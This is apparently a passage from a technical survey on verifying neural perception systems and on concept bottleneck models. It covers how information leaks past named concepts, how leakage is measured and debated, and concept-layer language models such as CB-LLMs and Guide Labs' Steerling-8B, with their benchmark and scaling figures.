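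*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with part of this problem by measuring TaxiNet separately in bright and dark conditions. It gives counts for four combinations of position and heading. When the plane was on the line and heading straight, TaxiNet was right for 91 percent of the bright images but only 44 percent of the dark ones. It classified the plane as turned to one particular side in 54 percent of the dark images. When the plane was off the line but heading straight, accuracy fell from 85 percent in bright conditions to 11 percent in dark ones. A single table averaged over both conditions would understate TaxiNet's accuracy in bright conditions and greatly overstate it in dark ones.

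The paper gives each condition, or scenario, its own probabilistic model. It then looks for a limit ε on the chance of failure that holds even as scenarios change:

1. Choose a value of ε. Consider every probability distribution over the plane's states for which the chance of failure is at most ε, whichever scenario comes next.
2. Use a solver to check that, if the plane gets through any scenario without failing, the resulting distribution still meets this condition.
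3. If the check fails, choose a larger ε and try again.

Once the check succeeds, the limit applies to any sequence of the tested scenarios, provided that the starting distribution meets the condition. With ε = 0.01, for example, the chance of failure over ten scenarios is at most 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent. Darkness can last for any length of time. The limit does not cover snow if nobody has measured TaxiNet in snow. Shorter disturbances within a scenario, such as a single shadow, can still produce errors that depend on each other.

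For some sensors, engineers can calculate the images instead of sampling them. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2019), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, analyze a robot that steers by LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. With an exact map of the obstacles, a tester can calculate what the scanner measures from any position. They divide the map into regions where each measurement is a linear function of the robot's position. They then build a finite model of the robot and its network, and calculate the starting states from which the robot can never hit an obstacle. This is model abstraction, since the network still receives the full scan. There is no comparable formula for cameras that describes how a taxiway looks in every kind of weather.

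General-purpose tools do not yet fill this gap. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues lists several verifiers for convolutional networks, the usual type for processing images, but all of them check single decisions. Each check covers only a specified set of images, typically slightly altered versions of one image. The methods the survey lists for whole runs apply to simpler networks or to separately learned safety certificates.

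## Concept bottleneck models and the information that leaks past them

Because the inputs to their Pong agent had names, Delfosse and colleagues could see that it was following the wrong object. *Concept bottleneck models* apply the same idea to image classifiers. The model first estimates whether each human-named concept on a fixed list is present, then predicts its answer from those estimates. For example, it might estimate "black wings" and "hooked bill" before choosing a bird species. If the answer depended on the image only through yes-or-no values for these concepts, a person could read the reasons for it, and a tester could check the second step without any images. In practice, the estimates often carry information about the image beyond the concepts they are named after.

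### From image to concepts to label

Similar designs date back to at least 2009, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave them their name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. An encoder h turns an image x into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. A label predictor g turns the scores into an answer, so the whole model computes g(h(x)). For every training image, someone has to supply both the correct label y and the true concepts c. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, restate the three training methods from the original paper:

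- *Independent*: h learns to predict c from x, and g learns to predict y from the true concepts c. The designer connects them only afterwards.
- *Sequential*: h learns to predict c, and then g learns to predict y from the scores that h produces.
- *Joint*: h and g learn together by minimizing λ × (concept error) + (label error).

The constant λ sets how much weight the training loss gives to errors in predicting the concepts. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no particular meaning. Only joint training lets errors in predicting the label change the encoder.

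Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. One used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The concepts were 112 attributes, such as wing color. The other used about 36,000 knee X-rays. The model estimated ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then graded arthritis from 0 to 4.

| Training | Accuracy on birds | Root-mean-square error on X-rays (grades) |
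|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 0.441 |

On X-rays, the concept models did slightly better than the ordinary network. On birds, they were less accurate than the ordinary network, by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and 6.5 with independent training.

### Correcting a concept

The label predictor is often a simple weighted sum. Suppose it computes the arthritis grade as 0.5 + 2 × (narrowing) + 1 × (bone spurs), and the encoder gives an X-ray scores of 0.1 for narrowing and 0.9 for spurs. The grade is then 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.6. A radiologist who sees that the joint is clearly narrowed can change the narrowing score from 0.1 to 1, which raises the grade to 3.4. Researchers call this an *intervention*. An ordinary network contains no number that the radiologist could recognize and correct.

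Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concept scores with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Some models give the label predictor the encoder's raw outputs instead of first converting them to values between 0 and 1. A completely certain "yes" then corresponds to infinity. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the usual workaround of using the 95th percentile of the outputs for "yes" and the 5th for "no", and criticizes it as having no basis in probability theory.

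In the standard design, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. A person who confirms that a bird has a black crown still has to correct "black throat" separately, although the two usually occur together. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) adds a set of typical profiles, such as "uniformly black bird". Each correction makes the profiles that fit it more likely, which updates the scores of all the other concepts. On the bird photographs, five corrections raised accuracy from 72 to 97 percent, compared with 67 to 77 percent for a standard model that rounds its concepts to yes or no.

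These figures are for a person who is always right. When Park made a fifth of the answers wrong, the standard model's accuracy, averaged over the whole sequence of corrections, fell from 96 to 83 percent. The model with profiles dropped from 99 to 82 percent if it treated every answer as correct, but only to 94 percent if it allowed for mistakes.

How much corrections help depends on which concepts they get wrong, as well as how many. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial tasks in which the true rule connecting concepts to labels is known. In one, a model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types. A language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80 percent of the questions about the robots' parts correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42 percent of the possible gain in accuracy, but the language model's achieved only 11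 percent. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

### What concept embeddings gave up

Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, were an attempt to regain the accuracy that the bottleneck costs. For each concept, the encoder produces a probability p and two lists of numbers, called embeddings. One stands for "present" and the other for "absent". The label predictor receives the blend

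p × (present embedding) + (1 − p) × (absent embedding).

If a person changes the concept to "yes", the model passes on only the "present" embedding. To prepare the model for this, training sets some randomly chosen concepts to their true values.

In Park's experiments, each embedding had 16 numbers. The model with embeddings classified birds with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 67.5 percent for a model with one score per concept. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the accuracies were 42.4 percent and 39.3 percent, respectively.

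With embeddings, the named concepts no longer determine the answer. Training compares only p with the true concept, so the embeddings can contain anything else about the image that helps predict the label. For 112 bird concepts, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers. Parisini and colleagues point to an experiment from the original work on these models, in which removing up to 90 percent of the bird concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged.

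Embeddings can make interventions look more effective than they are. When training sets a concept to its true value, the label predictor always receives the embedding that matches that value, so the encoder can learn to put more information about the label into that embedding than into the other. A person who later corrects the concept selects the more informative embedding, and the answer improves partly because of that extra information. Parisini and colleagues found this effect in two of five datasets.

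### How a score of 0.81 can carry the answer

*Leakage* is information that passes through the concept scores beyond what the named concepts are supposed to carry. Suppose half the images show crows, half show ravens, and all the birds have black wings. The encoder gives crows a "black wings" score of 0.81 and ravens 0.83. Both scores mean "yes", so every concept prediction is correct. The label predictor computes

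1,000 × (score − 0.82)

and answers "raven" if the result is positive. Crows get −10 and ravens get +10. The model identifies every bird from a concept that is the same for both species. If a person now confirms the black wings by setting the score to 1, the result is +180, and every crow becomes a raven.

Joint training encourages this. The usual penalty for a concept that is present is −ln(score), which is 0.211 for a crow and 0.186 for a raven. Scoring the crows at 0.83 too would reduce this penalty by about 0.024 per crow, but the label predictor could then do no better than chance at telling the species apart, and its penalty would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per image. A larger λ increases the penalty for keeping the scores different, but training can shift the scores to 0.998 and 0.999 and give the label predictor a larger weight to compensate. In the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, raising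 λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Above a λ of about 10, the models often learned the label poorly or leaked more again.

A concept's score can carry more information than whether the concept is present. With two decimals, about 50 different scores count as "yes". Two concepts that are both present can therefore have about 2,500 combinations of scores, more than enough to encode any of the 200 bird species.

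A model has *soft* concepts if it passes on the scores themselves, and *hard* concepts if it first rounds each score to 0 or 1, so that 0.81 and 0.83 both become 1. In the notation for a coarsening map in a middle layer, a hard model computes g(q(h(x))), where q is the rounding, and a soft model computes g(h(x)). Rounding lowers accuracy only slightly when the concepts cover the task well. Park measured 67.3 percent accuracy on birds with hard concepts and 67.5 percent with soft ones. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 38.0 and 39.3 percent.

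Hard concepts can still leak information. If errors in predicting the label can change the encoder, it may learn to output "no black wings" for crows, although this lowers its concept accuracy and so is easier to notice. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that hard concepts leak, though less than soft ones. Under independent training, label errors don't affect the encoder, and Parisini and colleagues treat hard models trained this way as free of leakage by definition. But if the encoder happens to miss black wings mostly on crows, its output still carries some information about the species.

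A concept's score can leak information about other concepts as well as the label. For example, the "black wings" score might be slightly higher for birds that also have a hooked bill. The model can use this information if it misjudges the bill, but anyone who corrects the wing score also erases it.

Parisini and colleagues describe how leakage could harm a patient. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that doctors can see in a tissue sample, such as how aggressive the tumor looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. During training, the model may learn to encode this information in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the tumor's aggressiveness.

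### Measuring leakage

The formal definition uses *mutual information*. I(A; B) is the average number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. Let C be a true concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, and Y the label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the label as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

Leakage between concepts has the same form, with another true concept in place of Y. In the example, the true concept is always "yes", so it carries 0 bits of information about the species. The score carries 1 bit, which fully identifies which of the two equally common species the bird is.

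Current measures estimate this excess in different ways:

- Parisini and colleagues subtract I(C; Y) from I(Ĉ; Y), divide by the total uncertainty about the label, and average over the concepts, counting negative values as zero. The crow and raven model scores 1, the maximum. A similar formula covers leakage between concepts.
- Makonnen and colleagues estimate I(Y; Ĉ | C) for all concepts together, which is what the scores reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true concepts. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, and measure how much better the second predicts the label. This can detect information that is spread over several scores. In their tests on artificial data, the estimate generally fell as they hid less information in the scores, but it was sometimes negative, which real information cannot be.
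- Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, start with the concepts that should say least about the label and add the rest one by one. At each step, they compare a classifier that uses the predicted concepts with one that uses the true concepts. If the predicted concepts work better, they are leaking.

Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on artificial images of colored shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both identified every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the scores with the true concepts, the first model remained perfect, but the second was right only about a third of the time. Their measure of label leakage distinguished the two models. Across eight test settings, its correlation with the accuracy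 that models lost after this replacement ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. An older measure's correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and that measure indicated leakage even in hard models.

They also found that leakage usually increased when they removed some of the concepts, and when the label predictor was too simple for the task. Designers often use a weighted sum as the label predictor because people can read it. But if a label depends on having exactly one of two features, no weighted sum of the true concepts can express this. In joint training, the encoder can compute the answer and include it in the concept scores. A simpler label predictor can therefore shift more of the computation into the encoder, which people can't read.

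### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) examined which parts of an image influenced each concept score. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, it showed that an encoder can predict a concept accurately while using features other than those that define it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed that soft scores let the label predictor use information about other concepts or about the label itself.

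Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage comes from the design. Training requires each part of the middle layer to contain enough information to predict its concept, but allows it to contain other information too. In the worst case, a part could contain the entire image and still meet the requirement.

They tested this by leaving relevant properties off the concept list. One dataset shows a robot arm holding an object. The label was the object's shape, and the researchers left the arm's horizontal position off the list. They then measured how much the middle layer reduced uncertainty about the missing property, beyond what the true concepts revealed. In the bird dataset, they left out more than half of the attribute groups.

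| Model | Robot arm: uncertainty removed | Robot arm: accuracy | Birds: uncertainty removed | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embeddings | 43.2% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal bottleneck | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The standard concept model predicted the object's shape almost perfectly, but the listed concepts alone allow only about 25 percent accuracy, so most of its accuracy came from information that leaked past them. On birds, it retained as much information about the missing attributes as the ordinary network did.

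The last row of the table shows their remedy, a *minimal* concept bottleneck model, at its strictest setting. For a yes-or-no concept, the model sets a target of +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no" and penalizes the encoder for any distance from the target. It also adds random noise to each value before passing it on. Crows and ravens would then both be close to +3, and the noise would hide any small difference between them. At this setting, the model removed the hidden information completely for the robot arm but only partly for birds, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is still difficult for varied images.

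### Scrambled concepts and rounded answers

In a test published in November 2026, Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images but left the class labels correct, so a photograph of a ship might be labeled with the concepts of a horse. He then retrained each model. The shuffled concepts contain no information about the image, so a model that depends on them should do no better than chance.

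Chance on CIFAR-100 is 1 percent. Hard models, including Park's, scored 1 percent, and a model that captures correlations between concepts in a different way scored 5 percent. A *label-free* model, which gets its concept labels from a vision-language model rather than people, scored 65 percent, about the same as with the correct labels. Its 892 concept names therefore barely affected its accuracy. The test measures how much a design can leak after retraining, which may differ from how much a particular finished model leaks.

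Interventions on the properly trained models supported the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, correcting 50 of the 143 concepts lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 87 to 78 percent and raised the hard model's from 87 to 89 percent.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested for leakage without retraining the model. They rounded its concept scores, so that 0.81 became 1 and 0.12 became 0. Rounding doesn't change the model's answer about any concept, so any drop in accuracy must come from losing the information in the decimals. They applied the test to robot classifiers that had learned from automatically generated concepts. The label-free model was right 72 percent of the time before they corrected its concepts and 54 percent after they corrected all of them. Rounding its own answers caused a similar drop, so the corrections did harm mainly by erasing leaked information. They found the same effect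 on two real datasets.

Human concept labels are expensive because a dataset with a hundred concepts needs a hundred extra labels per image. Vision-language models can supply the labels automatically, but Debole and colleagues found that these labels can differ considerably from those of experts, and that concept bottleneck models often predicted the right class from poor concepts.

The shortage of labeled data also limits what researchers know about concept models in general. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the CUB bird photographs. Some of the concept labels in that dataset are noisy or missing, and correcting a bird's attributes has no clear practical purpose.

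### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped to design concept embedding models, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because concept lists are usually incomplete. Experts cannot label everything, and they may not know in advance which concepts a task requires. If the list lacks "scales", a model that can use only the listed concepts will confuse reptiles with other animals. In the terms used for coarse inputs, an incomplete list produces mixed cells, because animals that need different labels have the same concepts. The model can tell them apart only by using information from outside the list.

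On this view, leakage is harmless, and is called *benign leakage*, if the model's internal representation splits into a part for the named concepts and a remainder, R, and two conditions hold. R must contain all the information about the label that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must sit in the part that an intervention overwrites. The crow and raven model fails because the same number holds both the concept and the clue to the species, so overwriting that number to confirm the concept erases the clue.

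To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, which is the label error after setting every concept to its true value. With a flexible enough label predictor, the lowest error that training can reach is

H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C),

where H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the concepts are known. The model cannot change H(Y | C), so it can reduce the error only by putting more information about the label into R. A clue hidden in the decimals of a concept score is useless here, because the true value overwrites it.

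The proof covers only the first condition. For the second, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. It is simpler for the label predictor to read a concept where the intervention puts it than for the encoder to store a second copy elsewhere. As evidence, the paper describes an ordinary network that had never been trained with a concept penalty but responded to interventions after training with the new term.

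The main experiment compared two models that used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. One predicted the label from those concepts alone and was trained independently. The other also had a *residual channel* of 500 unlabeled numbers and was trained with the new term. The model with the residual channel identified 73.3 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6 percent for the other, and predicted the concepts about equally well. It also reached higher accuracy when people corrected concepts.

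Espinosa Zarlenga then looked at the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, although one had 522 inputs and the other only 22. Without the new term, they shared only 2.0. Two concept-only models that started training from different random values shared 4.5. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that critics who call the concept-only model interpretable have to explain why the 522-input model is not. Many of their objections cannot be tested, because the critics never define interpretability in a measurable way. A partial explanation from an accurate model may also be more useful than the same explanation from an inaccurate one.

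However, the five largest weights are little help in judging the combined influence of the other 517 inputs. The difference in accuracy means that, for at least a quarter of the images, the model with the residual channel was right and the concept-only model was wrong. A person reading the 22 concepts would probably not learn why the models differed on those images.

Parisini and colleagues advise designers to conclude that a task does not suit a concept-based approach if even a complex label predictor cannot predict accurately from the true concepts and nobody can supply the missing ones. They are particularly concerned about high-risk uses such as medicine.

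Leaked information may also be unreliable in new situations. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this as a legitimate concern but does not try to resolve it. In the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on six of ten types of foot and tested them on all ten. None of the concepts described the new types. The concept embeddings did carry the shape of the new feet, since a separate classifier trained on those feet could read it with 99 percent accuracy. But classifiers trained only on the familiar feet were right 30 to 90 percent of the time. The label predictor has the same problem, because it learns to read the leaked information from familiar cases. When a concept was missing, none of the four concept designs in the experiment did better than an ordinary network, even after perfect corrections. The experiment did not include Espinosa Zarlenga's model with the residual channel and the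 new training term.

### What a tester can still check

Leakage splits mixed cells in a way the tester cannot see. Suppose a tester tries the crow and raven predictor on the two values of "black wings", 0 and 1. In the running model, the predictor receives 0.81 and 0.83 instead, so a complete test of the named concepts covers none of the model's actual behavior. With hard concepts, the tester and the running system use the same inputs.

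A hard model with the 22 bird concepts has 2^22, or about 4.2 million, possible concept lists. At a million runs per second, a tester can try them all in about four seconds and prove, for instance, that the model never predicts "raven" when the black wings are absent. Adding 500 unlabeled numbers makes the list of cases endless. If the label predictor is a weighted sum and nothing limits those numbers, they can outweigh any concept, and the tester cannot prove the rule about ravens. Interventions remain useful on average when leakage is benign, but this is not guaranteed for any particular image.

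A designer could recover some guarantees by limiting the residual channel. If the channel can change the difference between two species' scores by at most 2, the concepts alone determine which species scores higher whenever the scores computed from them differ by more than 2. The designer could also round the channel's output to one of a few values. Eight values would raise the number of cases to about 34 million, which is still easy to enumerate. The tester could then prove rules that hold for every value, although nobody would know what the values meant, as with the unlabeled symbols in the Pong machine of Koul and colleagues. Both restrictions would give up some of the accuracy that the residual channel was meant to restore.

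The conflict disappears when the designer can list every relevant concept. Skirzyński and colleagues also built a task in which a model checks images of completed Sudoku boards, partly handwritten. A board is valid if each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 blocks contains every digit once, so 27 concepts determine the answer exactly. The models could leave any board to a person but had to be right on 99 percent of the boards they judged. The standard concept model judged 80 percent of the boards, compared with 3 percent for an ordinary network.

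Even when the list of concepts is complete, the encoder can get some of them wrong. If it gets each concept wrong 1 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, about 24 percent of boards will have at least one wrong concept. At 3 percent, about 56 percent will. When Skirzyński and colleagues lowered the resolution of the images, each concept became only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards that the standard model could judge alone fell from 80 to 59 percent.

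## Language models with a built-in concept layer

Twenty-seven concepts are enough to determine whether a Sudoku board is valid, but nobody can list all the concepts that determine the next word of an arbitrary text. A designer who adds a concept layer to a language model therefore has to decide how to handle information that the listed concepts don't capture. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built text classifiers that use only named concepts, and text generators that also need an unlabeled path.

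### Classifying text

The classifiers, which Sun and colleagues call CB-LLMs, sort texts into between 2 and 14 classes, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews. The method has five steps:

1. ChatGPT suggests concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews.
2. A small language model scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
3. A correction step sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
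4. A pretrained language model and a new concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A final layer learns to predict the class from a weighted sum of the concepts, using as few of them as it can.

On four datasets with 208 to 476 concepts each, these classifiers' accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary network's, and slightly higher on two of the datasets. Without the correction step, their accuracy was about 1 to 5 points lower than the ordinary network's.

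The correction step uses the correct label to change the concept scores. If a happy customer complains about the price, the training target for "overpriced" becomes zero, because that concept belongs to the negative class. The concept layer therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". Part of the accuracy gain may come from this leakage.

People can still use the concepts to change the classifier. When Sun and colleagues switched off the concept "overpriced", 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79 percent of those reviews complained about the price.

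### Generating text

For text generation, Sun and colleagues put a second, unlabeled layer beside the concept layer. The output layer uses both to choose the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Without further measures, the model could carry all the information it needs in the unlabeled layer, without using the concepts.

To discourage this, they train a simple classifier to guess the concept from the unlabeled layer, while training that layer to make the classifier's guesses uninformative. They discard the classifier after this *adversarial training*.

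They tested the design on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model, using only each dataset's classes as concepts. To steer the model, they set one concept to a high value and the others to zero, then checked whether the generated text belonged to the chosen class. They also measured the text's perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Texts | Concepts | Steering success | Success without adversarial training | Perplexity | Perplexity of ordinary model |
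|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 2 | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 4 | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Perplexity rose on three of the four datasets and nearly doubled on Yelp reviews. Sun and colleagues consider these differences minor because disfluent text can have a perplexity of about 500. But a model with 14 concepts is far from being able to describe its reasons for writing arbitrary text.

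Sun and colleagues also trained a chatbot with four concepts: harmful request, harmless request, harmful answer and harmless answer. It recognized harmful requests with 99.96 percent accuracy, and its answers matched the chosen setting, harmful or harmless, about 91 percent of the time. A user who can change this setting can also choose harmful answers.

### Labeling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a much larger attempt, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The model has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 that it learned without names. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right.

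Existing concept lists were too small or too narrow, so Guide Labs made a new one. A language model assigned short tags to 44 million passages, producing about 14 million different tags. A program grouped these into 80,000 clusters, dropped the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. Nearly all the resulting concepts are topics, such as "fire behavior and resistance". The list also includes about 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups, and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment. Another network then labeled about 11 billion passages with these concepts.

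The labels are useful but imprecise. A language model rated how strongly the labeled concepts were present in new passages, giving an average of 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means moderately present. Guide Labs also showed people the words most typical of each of 100 concepts, and in 55 percent of responses, people found that the words formed a recognizable concept. When they later compared possible names for some of these concepts, they rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

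### Splitting the hidden state

At each position in the text, Steerling's transformer, the main part of the network, produces a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state, h. An ordinary language model passes h straight to the output layer, which scores every possible token. Steerling first divides h into three parts:

- The *known part*, k̂, comes from the named concepts. A small network gives each concept a strength between 0 and 1, and each concept has its own fixed list of 4,096 numbers. The known part is the sum of these lists, each multiplied by its concept's strength.
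- The *unknown part*, û, is the same kind of sum over the 101,196 unnamed concepts.
- The *residual*, ε, is whatever remains: ε = h − k̂ − û.

To keep explanations short, the finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position. The output layer then receives k̂ + û + ε. Since this layer only computes weighted sums, the score of a token y splits exactly into three terms:

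score(y) = k̂·W(y) + û·W(y) + ε·W(y),

where W(y) is the output layer's list of weights for y, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, h = (3, 1), and the weights for the token "bank" are (2, 1). The score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If k̂ = (1, 0) and û = (1.5, 0.5), then ε = (0.5, 0.5), and the three terms of the score are 2, 3.5 and 1.5. The known term is itself the sum of one contribution from each named concept.

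### The training losses

Steerling learns by minimizing the sum of four losses:

- The *language loss* penalizes wrong predictions of masked tokens.
- The *concept loss* compares the concept strengths with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model first calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − strength) over all tokens. If all 150 tokens in a passage have a strength of 0.01, this probability is already about 78 percent.
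- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unknown part to match what is left of h after subtracting the concepts in the labels. If it succeeds and the named concepts are predicted correctly, the residual is zero.
- The *independence loss* penalizes correlations between the known and unknown parts, so that they do not carry the same information.

Early in training, the concept strengths were unreliable, so the model often used the correct labels instead. This also limited leakage, as independent training does in image classifiers. Guide Labs gradually reduced the use of correct labels to zero, since no labels are available when the model runs. It also dropped some of the residual at random during training, at a rate of 10 percent at first and 30 percent later, to make the model rely more on concepts.

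### Nothing has been removed

The residual is h minus the two concept parts, so the three add up to h. When nobody steers the model, its output layer therefore receives the same numbers as it would without the concept layer. In the example above, if the concept networks failed and output only zeros, the residual would be (3, 1) and the score of "bank" would still be 7.

An exact split is not evidence that the concepts explain the prediction, because any two lists of numbers can add up to h with the right residual. The explanation depends on whether training has given the concepts their intended meanings and kept the residual small.

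Guide Labs measures the second condition by *concept contribution*. For each prediction, this is the sum of the absolute values of the known and unknown terms, divided by the same sum for all three terms. Steerling averages 0.876. In the example, it would be (2 + 3.5)/7, or about 0.79, even though the named concepts supply only 2 of the 7 points. A high value can therefore come mostly from unnamed concepts. A small residual can also determine which of two tokens with similar scores ranks higher.

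To test the effect of removing the residual, Guide Labs trained a smaller model, with about 1 billion parameters, both with and without it. Without the residual, all information had to pass through the concepts, so concept contribution was 1 by definition. But this version's loss stayed well above the other's throughout training. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings to a passage, leveled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. Guide Labs kept the residual because of this penalty and because it did not know how the penalty would grow in larger models.

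Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the concepts carry much of what those benchmarks need. Because the model was trained with the residual, the result doesn't show that a model can learn equally well without one.

### What the layer costs

An earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), described interpretability as a "fixed tax", a small penalty that stays constant as the model grows. The post's formula has no residual. Guide Labs later tested a similar claim more thoroughly, using models that keep the residual.

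The study compares left-to-right and diffusion models with and without a concept layer. For each budget of computing operations, C, the researchers trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss and the model size that achieves it. They then fitted the lowest loss as proportional to C^a and the best size as proportional to C^b. A third fit estimates the loss floor, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The table gives 90 percent confidence intervals in parentheses.

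| Model | Loss exponent a | Size exponent b | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.571 to 0.707) | 1.19 (0.61 to 1.36) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.074 to −0.070) | 0.503 (0.442 to 0.598) | 1.94 (1.00 to 2.10) |

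Guide Labs concludes that the concept layer shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount. Taken literally, the loss exponents imply that ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 15 percent for both kinds of concept model, compared with 13 and 11 percent for the ordinary models. The concept models would then eventually overtake the ordinary ones, and their loss floors are lower too.

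Guide Labs attributes the steeper improvement to a handicap at small sizes. The concept list is the same for every model, so it makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest one and 4 percent in Steerling. As the models grow, the handicap shrinks and the loss falls faster. This explanation is plausible, but it means we can't tell from the fitted curves how much the concept layer still hurts performance in big models.

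The size exponent is also uncertain. Adding the concept layer raises it in left-to-right models and lowers it in diffusion models, though the confidence intervals for diffusion models overlap. An appendix gives the exponent for diffusion models with the concept layer as 0.503 in its table but 0.686 in its text. If the higher value is correct, the exponent rises in diffusion models too.

The comparison also includes only ordinary models trained with at most 10^20 operations, and Steerling used 760 times as many. Guide Labs predicted Steerling's loss fairly accurately from the smaller concept models (2.61, against an actual 2.72). But measuring the concept layer's effect on loss at Steerling's size would require an ordinary model with the same training.

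More fundamentally, all these models keep the residual, so their output layers still receive everything in h. The small performance penalty comes from adding concept labels and extra training losses to a model that can still use all its information. It is only weak evidence of how large the penalty would be if a language model had to depend on concepts alone. The best evidence here on that question is the lasting penalty in the smaller test.

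Comparisons with other companies' models are harder to interpret because the training data and methods differ too. Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models from 2023 to 2025 that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The last two columns below separate GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from the other six benchmarks.

| Model | Average of seven | GSM8K | Average of other six |
|---|---|---|---|
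| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on average only because of GSM8K. Its score on that test rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during a final stage of training that included more mathematics. Its average on the other six benchmarks is the lowest in the table. Some of this gap may be unrelated to concepts, because all six other models used more computation. Guide Labs also found that masking too many tokens late in the main training run had damaged the model's general knowledge, but the final stage restored it.

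### Explaining and steering the output

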